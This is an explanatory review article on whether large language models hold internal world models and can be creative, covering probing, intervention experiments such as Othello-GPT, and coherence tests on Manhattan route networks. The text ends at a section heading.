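# Whether large language models have internal world models and can do original research

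## What do "world model" and "creativity" mean when said of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies train them on enormous collections of text, and the trained models can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about how they do this. Some think, and others doubt, that training on text gives a system a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of some domain, with rules for how that state changes, which the system can use to predict or plan. Researchers also disagree about creativity, specifically whether these systems can produce original ideas or only recombine and search through what people have already written.

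Vague terms make both disputes worse. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Many of them may have been disagreeing about what the words mean.

### How a language model works

The model's unit is the token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

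$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To write, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model is a neural network that turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens and transforms the result. The final list at the last position determines the prediction. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The network computes them anew for every input, whereas its parameters, the billions of settings that govern the computation, stay fixed after training. Claims about a model's "internal states" are nearly always about its activations.

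Training has two stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. Nobody supplies a list of facts about the world. Post-training is shorter and often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers and the procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Training with such checks reinforces a line of reasoning that ends in a correct answer, even if nobody had ever written that reasoning down. The common remark that these systems "just predict the next word" therefore describes how they produce output, but not everything that training selects for.

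An agent is a language model set to pursue a goal over many steps with tools. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes the machinery in deliberately unimpressive terms, as the same next-token prediction run in a loop. A program gives the model the user's request, the latest result from outside and a summary of earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and a snippet of code, the program runs the code, and the output goes into the next prompt. This description is accurate, but the loop also lets the system test its guesses and discard the bad ones.

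### "World model", from Craik to reinforcement learning

The idea of a world model is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Early programs contained such models, built by hand. According to Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 centred on a model of the game that it updated after every move. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a later example, SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop. These hand-built models did not scale to messier settings, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who declared that "the world is its own best model",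 had given up on them by the late 1980s.

Machine learning revived the notion in a narrower sense. In reinforcement learning, a world model is a component that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action, so that an agent can test a plan before carrying it out. Designers decide where this component sits and how it learns. Nobody builds one into a language model, and it is an open question whether training produces one anyway. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks an entirely new architecture is necessary. Companies also announce products called world models, which Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes as a separate category of AI that aims to simulate the physical world.

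### Maps, working models and simulators

A yes-or-no answer to whether a system has a world model hides how much world models differ. In *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Jacob Andreas of MIT sorts them by the questions they can answer and the work the user must do to get an answer.

A street map is a static model. It can answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as whether the library or the school is nearer the station, but it cannot show where the traffic will be at five o'clock. A tide clock is a fixed working model. Its hand goes round about once every twelve hours and twenty-five minutes to show when high water is due. Because that motion is built in, the clock cannot show how a new harbour wall would change the tide. A flight simulator can answer what-if questions, since a pilot can fail an engine or ice up the wings and see what happens. Andreas's own examples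 are three models of the solar system: a chart of the planets, an orrery (a clockwork model with a crank) and a full gravitational simulation. To show with an orrery what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, one would have to take it apart and rebuild it with new orbits.

Andreas put language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way. He thought they began to move higher when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. Today's leading models routinely write out such steps, so by his reasoning they would rank higher now than in 2024. Mitchell was more reserved and knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation inside language models. She also questioned the whole scale, because a map needs a reader and it is not obvious what would do the reading inside a network.

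### Information, use and coherence

People use the phrase "the model has a world model" to make three different claims. The first is that the model's activations contain information about the world. The second is that the model uses this information to produce its output. The third, and most demanding, is that the information is coherent as a whole. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

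Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the claim about information a form that experiments can test. Let $w$ be a state of the world and $\alpha$ the process that turns it into data, for instance someone writing down the moves of a game. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into activations. Let $\varphi$ be a simplified description of the world, such as the position of the pieces. The activations contain a model of that description if there is a simple function $g$ with

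$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w)$$

In words, reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. A probe is a small separate predictor that researchers train to be $g$. It has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself, and researchers would learn little about the network from its success.

Statistics about which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so even a simple probe can find such a map in the activations when the network has done little computation of its own. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could extract it directly from the input. They call it "emergent" if no such function could extract it from the output either, which rules out cases where the task itself requires the representation. Their definition is weaker than the reinforcement-learning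 one because it requires only a representation of states, not of how actions change them.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em and then probed it for the rank of a player's hand (a pair, two pairs and so on). A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a more powerful two-layer probe about 98%. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the model develops an internal representation of poker hands. This conclusion is open to doubt, because the two-layer probe may do better by working out part of the ranking itself. And because they only read the activations, the experiment cannot show that the model relies on hand rank when it predicts the next move.

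To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues' standard example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. Its makers found a single artificial neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. So the network used the information, at least for the tone of what it wrote. Researchers have run similar tests on Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

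Coherence is a still stricter requirement. A coherent system treats two descriptions of the same state alike and descriptions of different states differently. The alternative is a set of heuristics, local rules that give right answers in many cases without representing the underlying state. Mitchell's example is a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. A system can do very well using heuristics. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* reports that one model gave near-perfect driving directions in New York City, even though the street map implicit in its answers included roads that do not exist, and that its performance plummeted when researchers closed some streets.

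Li and colleagues think that many networks combine a partial world model with assorted heuristics. In general-purpose systems, they suspect that researchers will find, at most, world models that cover particular contexts.

### What counts as creative

Under the standard definition in psychology, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012, creativity requires originality and effectiveness. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that the 2012 article is the most cited in its journal. Other writers call the two requirements novelty and value. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) observe in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that ideas are arbitrary if they have novelty without value, and redundant if they have value without novelty. A correct result can still lack value, as when a proof checker certifies a theorem that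 nobody has any reason to care about.

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the one who has it, from historical novelty, where nobody has had it before. Some programs of the 1980s arrived at scientific generalisations that people had discovered centuries earlier, which is psychological novelty at most. Another program from that decade designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent, which is an example of historical novelty.

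*Creative Priming* (2026) argues that the distinction between ideas new to a language model and ideas new to humanity is disappearing, because a model trained on nearly everything written has few ideas left that would be new to it but not to humanity. This argument depends on knowing what was in the training data. If the data included the answer to a test question, which researchers call contamination, a correct answer may be new neither to the model nor to humanity.

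Boden also separates three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted set of rules. Once chemists had the ring structure of benzene, they spent many years working through the compounds it made possible.
- Transformational creativity changes a rule. Chemists had taken organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, and August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a closed ring made room for molecules that the old rule had excluded.

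Boden does not rank these kinds of creativity by worth. She says that the vast majority of what original scientists do is exploratory, and that Crick and Watson spent most of their time that way. She also admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. The same blur makes it hard to say whether an AI result was "truly" transformational.

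In 2009 Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three kinds for computers, because they lacked the world knowledge that people use to judge which combinations are valuable. Pretraining on much of the written record now gives language models a good deal of that knowledge. Recent writers tend to credit them with combinational and exploratory creativity, but not transformational creativity.

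Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that a language model stays within what humans have already conceived because it samples from a probability distribution over human language. They say this applies even to an agent that can build its own tools, since it builds them by the same sampling. Their argument doesn't prove that originality is impossible, because, as Andreas points out, a language model gives every string a probability above zero, including strings that state theories nobody has thought of. The question is whether training and search can make such strings likely enough to turn up. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that fine-tuning might push a model away from the human pattern.

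### Stochastic parrots, and what "genuine" might add

The best-known sceptical position comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), whose paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". The argument relies on a distinction that the linguist Emily Bender drew with Alexander Koller in 2020 between form, the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning, a relation between form and something outside language. Bender (2024) accepts that the distribution of words gives clues to similarity of meaning, but denies that this amounts to anything like understanding. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she also objects to the common misquotation "AI is a stochastic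 parrot". She explains that she has never said this, and that the phrase describes large language models when people use them to synthesise text.

The slogan is hard to fault as a description of pretraining, when a model sees only form. But it now covers several claims, as the forum essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* complains, and a critic who loses on one can switch to another. One is the empirical claim that a model is nothing but a table of transition statistics between tokens, which probes and interventions can provide evidence against. Another is the philosophical claim that form without contact with the world carries no meaning, which test scores can't settle. Sceptics have also made predictions about ability. According to a comment under the same essay, Bender and Koller said that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Today's models do that easily,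 though a defender could reply that, after post-training and with tools, they are no longer pure language models.

People who accept that a language model performs well often still question whether its world model or creativity is "genuine". Sometimes they mean that the system must produce its answers in the right way. *Do Large Language Models Have an Internal Understanding of the World?* (Millière and Buckner, 2025) connects this requirement to Blockhead, a philosopher's imaginary machine that converses perfectly by looking up stored replies. Most people would not call Blockhead intelligent. The requirement matters in practice because a system that looks up its answers will fail on questions it has no stored answer for.

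Other uses of "creativity" require an inner life. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that to *be* creative, as opposed to doing something creative, an agent needs its own motivation, learning that carries over from one experience to the next, and intentions. That kind of learning would affect what a system can do, but a proof can be correct even if the system that produced it had no interest in the subject. Boden sets aside whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question that nobody can currently answer.

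### Why people connect the two questions

Thinking up a theory involves working out what would follow if it were true, as well as stating it. If benzene were an open chain of carbon atoms, replacing one hydrogen atom should give different compounds depending on the atom's position, whereas a symmetrical ring allows only one. Kekulé's idea was valuable because chemists could work out consequences like this and check them. On Andreas's scale, this requires a simulator, which can show what the world would be like under a changed rule, while a map or an orrery has the old rule built in.

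In philosophy, abduction means inferring a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. Franceschelli and Musolesi say that language models usually reach their results by induction or deduction instead. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Keyon Vafa of Harvard says that people have always been able to move from good predictions to world models. AI systems mostly did not do this in the examples that he and his colleagues tested.

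Creativity depends less on a world model than it seems to. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that nature produces novel and valuable things, such as shells and leaves, with no agent behind the process. Automated research can work in a similar way. In the set-up of *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), a model proposes an idea and a change to some code, and the system tests the change and keeps it only if the result improves. The model therefore doesn't have to predict which changes will work. A system with a poor world model might still make discoveries where trials are quick and results are clear, as in software or in mathematics with a proof checker. It would be at a much greater disadvantage where each trial takes a year in a laboratory.

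## Do a model's internal states represent the things its text describes?

A language model can answer correctly for many reasons, so researchers who want to know whether it has a world model also probe its activations.

### How to train and test a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that reads the moves of a board game keeps track of one particular square. She runs the network on thousands of games. After each move she saves the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, $x$, along with the true state of the square: empty, black or white. A linear probe gives each state a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

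$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each state. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ to make the true state more probable, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on games left out of its training.

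If the probe does well, the network may have computed the state of the square. But the activations may only preserve the list of moves, and the probe may have learned to compute the square's state from that list. One check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing about the game.

Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task for words, the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

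$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the arbitrary labels has a selectivity of only two points, so its 97% is no reason to think the network represents the property. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more powerful probes of similar accuracy. Researchers still use the method. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

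### Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. A player places a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. The training data contained no board, colours or rules, and nothing to indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

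After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

The probe results were less clear. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on a random network. Probes with an extra layer, which can learn more complicated patterns, were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on a random network.

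Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this did not impress her, because a probe that powerful might have computed the board from a compressed list of the moves. The random network partly answers her objection, since its activations also preserve information about the moves and the same kind of probe did badly on them. But the trained network might have stored the move list in a form that was easier to decode, so her doubt was reasonable.

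In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square of an Othello board as "mine", "yours" or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. Using these labels instead of black, white or empty raised the probes' accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

The labels matter so much because a linear probe can add its inputs but can't multiply them. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a disc that is "mine" and $-1$ for one that is "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. A disc is black when $s\times t=+1$, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from a network that stores only $s$ and $t$. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attended only to every other move, as one would expect if it sorted the moves by player. Mitchell found this result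 much more persuasive, especially after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

### Flipping one square

An intervention can show whether the network uses this board, and an opening position is small enough to work through one by hand. Black starts with E3 and White replies with D3, which leaves these discs in the middle of the board:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
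| **C** | – | – | – | – | – |
| **D** | – | White | White | White | – |
| **E** | – | Black | Black | Black | – |

It is Black's turn, and the legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. White has just moved, so by Mitchell's description of the labels, white discs are "mine" and black discs are "yours". Suppose the probe for D4 gives invented scores of 4 for "mine", 1 for "yours" and −1 for empty. The softmax turns these into a probability of about 95% for "mine", which is the correct label because D4 holds a white disc.

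The researcher now adds a multiple of the probe's "yours" direction for D4 to the activations:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,w_{\text{yours}}$$

where $w_{\text{yours}}$ is the row of $W$ that scores "yours" and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the scores become 1 for "mine" and 5 for "yours", with empty still at −1, the probe reads D4 as "yours" with a probability of 98%. In other words, the disc on D4 is now black.

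On this altered board C4 is no longer legal, because the disc next to it is black and there is nothing to trap. D2 and D6 become legal, since each would trap a white disc against D4. The other four moves remain legal. A network that uses the board should drop C4 and add D2 and D6, even though the list of moves it received is still E3, D3. It can't have memorised this response, because no legal game reaches the altered board. White always has at least three discs after its first move, and here it has two.

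Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 reachable positions and 1,000 unreachable ones. Their edit was more laborious, adjusting the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded the new board from them. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on that board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable positions and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues simply added a vector, and averaged 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one.

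Li and colleagues had to edit several layers. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its old colour, and the change held only after they repeated the edit in later layers. This is consistent with later layers recomputing the board from information that the edit did not change.

However, Othello-GPT doesn't always need to work out the whole board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the network seems to combine the board with shortcuts. Researchers have since interpreted even the board representation as the product of many local rules.

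In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that different models had learned similar features. The original result therefore extends beyond the one small network in which it was found.

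### Hidden cards and unseen program states

An Othello player can see everything that matters, whereas a poker player has to guess at the other players' cards. If $z$ stands for the hidden cards and $h$ for everything that has happened so far, the ideal prediction of the next token is

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid h)=\sum_z p(x_{t+1}\mid z,h)\,p(z\mid h)$$

The last factor, $p(z\mid h)$, is a belief that assigns a probability to each possible set of hidden cards. In Othello, it would assign a probability of 1 to a single board.

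Besides hand ranks, Kamel and colleagues probed their poker model for traces of such beliefs. They trained a two-layer probe to predict a player's chance of winning while the other players' cards were masked. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with chances estimated by simulation, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. It is hard to credit the network with this result, because the signal was strongest in the earliest layers, which have only just taken in the player's cards, and the two-layer probe may again have done some of the computation itself. The chance of winning is also only a one-number summary of a belief about many possible hands.

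Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, took more care to separate what the model had learned from what the probe had learned. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid with short programs. Each program was preceded by five starting grids and the five grids it produced from them. The training text never showed where the robot was partway through a program. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

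Jin and Rinard probed the model's activations as it wrote, looking for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe had a combined score of 63.2%, and a two-layer probe 82.3%. But the activations may have held only the starting grid and the commands so far, and the probe may have learned to execute those commands itself.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" meant "move", "move" meant "turn left", and so on. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those states from the same activations. If the activations only recorded the commands, the probes should have learned either set of meanings about equally well. Instead, the linear probe's score fell from 63.2% to 53.1%, and the two-layer probe's from 82.3% to 76.1%. The model had therefore worked out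 some of the robot's movements itself. Still, the two-layer probe kept most of its score under meanings the model had never encountered, so 82.3% is a poor guide to how much of a program's execution the model represents.

### Places, dates and plausible events

These networks were small and each learned one narrow domain. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, brought the method to general-purpose models, Meta's Llama-2 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. They ran nearly 40,000 place names through the models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. To predict latitude and longitude they used ridge regression, a linear probe for continuous quantities:

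$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

$A$ holds the activations and $Y$ holds the true coordinates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. In the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it was not trained on, and a nonlinear probe did little better. The figure was 84% for the years in which historical figures died and only 36% for places within New York City.

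A probe could produce a map like this even if the activations recorded only which country each place was in. It could learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training. For these countries, the typical prediction was worse than about 16% of the alternatives, compared with 7% when the country was included and 50% for guessing. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. They called this weak evidence that the models had learned the geography themselves. The probe may also have been using rough geographic information already present in word statistics.

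A model could store a list of locations without knowing how anything works. Judging whether an event could happen comes closer to that knowledge. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this judgement in models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It used sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which classifies events as probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday).

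For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched sentences, subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and averaged the differences:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the activations at the full stops of the two sentences in pair $i$. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along $\bar v$. They tested these directions on other collections of sentences, including biological impossibilities, such as a person born with wings, and pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model gave to the whole sentence. Results for smaller models were mixed.

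The same directions also helped to predict how people judge events. Only 5% of people thought that someone could clean a cloud. A simple predictor using the directions in one Gemma model estimated 9%, while one using sentence probability estimated 57%. People were split on whether someone could stay awake for five days, with 53% thinking it possible, and the predictor using the directions estimated 67%. So these models represent something about what can happen that their word probabilities only partly reflect.

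Lepori and colleagues also pushed two models along these directions while they generated text. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone fixed the car with a" with items such as a screwdriver. When it was pushed towards the inconceivable, its completions included "smile" and "team". Other attempts had little effect, and Llama-3.2-3B still described people hitting a ball with a bat. The models' output became steadily more surprising as the push changed from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, but a larger disturbance of any kind might have the same effect. Lepori and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

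### Present but unused

The main objection to probing is that a network might encode a fact as a by-product of some other computation and never use it. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point about their own probes.

The Othello-GPT interventions answer the objection, because the predicted moves changed along with the board. The steering experiments on plausibility answer it only in part. Gurnee and Tegmark report some basic interventions on individual neurons that respond to place or time, but the evidence for their map as a whole comes from probes. The poker study included no interventions. Jin and Rinard's altered commands don't answer the objection either, because they changed what the probe had to predict, not the model. Their probe scores rose as the model got better at writing correct programs. This would be expected if the model used the robot's states, but both could also have improved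 without the model using them.

Unused representations do occur. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid and gave language models a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. As the walk went on, the activations for neighbouring words grew more alike, until they mirrored the grid. The measure of this is the Dirichlet energy,

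$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\|h_i-h_j\|^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy, which Lepori and colleagues divide by the total over all pairs, falls as neighbours become more similar.

Open models reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour when it formed the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, so that a few formatting tokens came before the answer. Their activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call a representation like this "inert".

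In a harder test, the models were given the walk, then examples of a rule such as "go two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models were right about 40% of the time. Some of them exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of 2025, could write out their reasoning first. They did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates.

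A better prompt can get a model to use such a map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same kind of task, preceded by solved examples from other grids. The words were in different places on each grid, so the models could not copy an answer. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, yet a probe could read the map of the new grid equally well with or without them.

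To test whether the models now relied more on the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the part of the activations that carried it and, for comparison, an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than erasing the unrelated part did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained solved examples. They had to retrain the probe and erase again many times, because one round could leave traces from which the network might rebuild the map. *Refit the Probe* gives the same warning in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

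A model's failure on one prompt is weak evidence that it lacks a representation, and a successful probe is weak evidence that it uses one. Matsutani and colleagues describe the use of representations they found as still partial, and they attribute some of the improvement to shortcuts such as ruling out candidate words. They tested only a fixed map, so their results don't show how a model represents a world that changes.

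## Are these internal representations coherent, or a patchwork of shortcuts?

Someone who has memorised a hundred routes across a city can give good directions without realising that two of the routes cross. Similarly, a network's activations might contain the right facts, and the network might use them, even if those facts don't fit together into one consistent world. Researchers who study coherence therefore look mostly at a model's answers and check whether a single map, board or law could account for all of them.

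### Two routes to the same junction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as street grids and board games. The legal moves in these domains depend only on the current state, so a coherent model must allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that reach the same state. It must also tell apart sequences that reach different states. Telling them apart is always possible because, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states differ in at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, provided the list of states has no duplicates.

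A town with four junctions can illustrate how the scores work. The junctions sit at the corners of a square, and no street joins the two southern ones.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | east to B, south to C |
| B (north-east) | west to A, south to D |
| C (south-west) | north to A |
| D (south-east) | north to B |

Every trip starts at A, where the model accepts east or south. Suppose that after this its predictions depend only on the last turn. After east it accepts west or south, after west it accepts east or south, after south it accepts only north, and after north it accepts only south. Every turn it accepts is legal, so it gets a perfect score on the usual test of whether the predicted next move is legal. But it has no map, and a driver who sets off south can only go up and down the same street.

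The compression score compares two routes to the same junction. It is 1 if the model accepts every continuation after the second route that it accepts after the first, and 0 otherwise.

| Junction | First route | Second route | Accepted only after the first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | east, west | south, north | east | 0 |
| B | east | east, south, north | west | 0 |
| C | south | east, west, south | nothing | 1 |
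| D | east, south | east, west, east, south | nothing | 1 |

The average is 0.5. The model fails at A and B because it treats a driver who arrives from the south differently from one who arrives along the top street.

For distinction, take routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ to different junctions $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $T$ be the continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, keeping only those where the difference first appears at the last turn. Let $M$ be the same set according to the model, meaning the continuations that it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

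$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{members of }T\text{ that the model accepts after }s_1\text{ but not }s_2}{\text{size of }T}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{members of }M\text{ that are legal from }q_1\text{ but not }q_2}{\text{size of }M}$$

The sequence "south, north" leads to A, and "south" leads to C. East and south are legal from A but not from C, so $T$ has two members. The model accepts only south at A, so its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1. If it also accepted west at A, which is illegal, its precision would drop to 1/2.

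C and D are harder to separate because both allow only north as the next turn. They differ two turns ahead, since "north, east" is legal from C but not from D. The model rejects that sequence after both routes, so its recall for this pair is 0, and its average recall over the two pairs is 0.25.

Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states. Its distinction recall is 0. A model that predicts the legal next moves perfectly in every state must have the right world model, but a model that is almost perfect may be far from having it.

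### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied the test to Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained separate networks on three sets of sequences, each sequence giving an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The first set contained the shortest path for each of several million real taxi rides, the second contained the shortest paths after they added imaginary traffic, and the third contained random wanderings.

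The networks gave excellent directions. For origins and destinations that they had not seen paired in training, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the current junction from the activations with at least 91% accuracy. The coherence scores were another matter:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
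|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A compression score of 0.10 is less bad than it sounds, because the test is strict. In these experiments a network "accepts" a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1%. A pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations passes that threshold after one route and misses it after the other, so a turn with a probability of 1.1% in one case and 0.9% in the other is enough. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures, which looks fairly coherent. At 0.0001% its compression rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11. The shortest-path network did badly on distinction at every setting.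 *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes testing models with adversarial sequences instead, partly to avoid these sensitive thresholds.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions by sampling 6,400 routes and fitting streets to them. Their procedure used real streets where it could and invented one only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. The map from the network trained on random walks still had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and flyovers crossing other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes alone do not explain the distortions in the network's map.

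At each step, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's chosen turn, with some fixed probability, by a different legal one, and the network had to continue from there. No streets closed in the experiment, though MIT's account of the work described street closures. The shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when 1% of turns were replaced, and to 8% when 10% were. The random-walk network's share was still 97% when half of its turns were replaced.

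The random-walk network also produced an impossible map, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a network fragile. Judging by the table, recovering from a wrong turn may depend more on telling junctions apart than on recognising when two routes lead to the same one, though three networks are too few to be sure.

### Planets that obey no law

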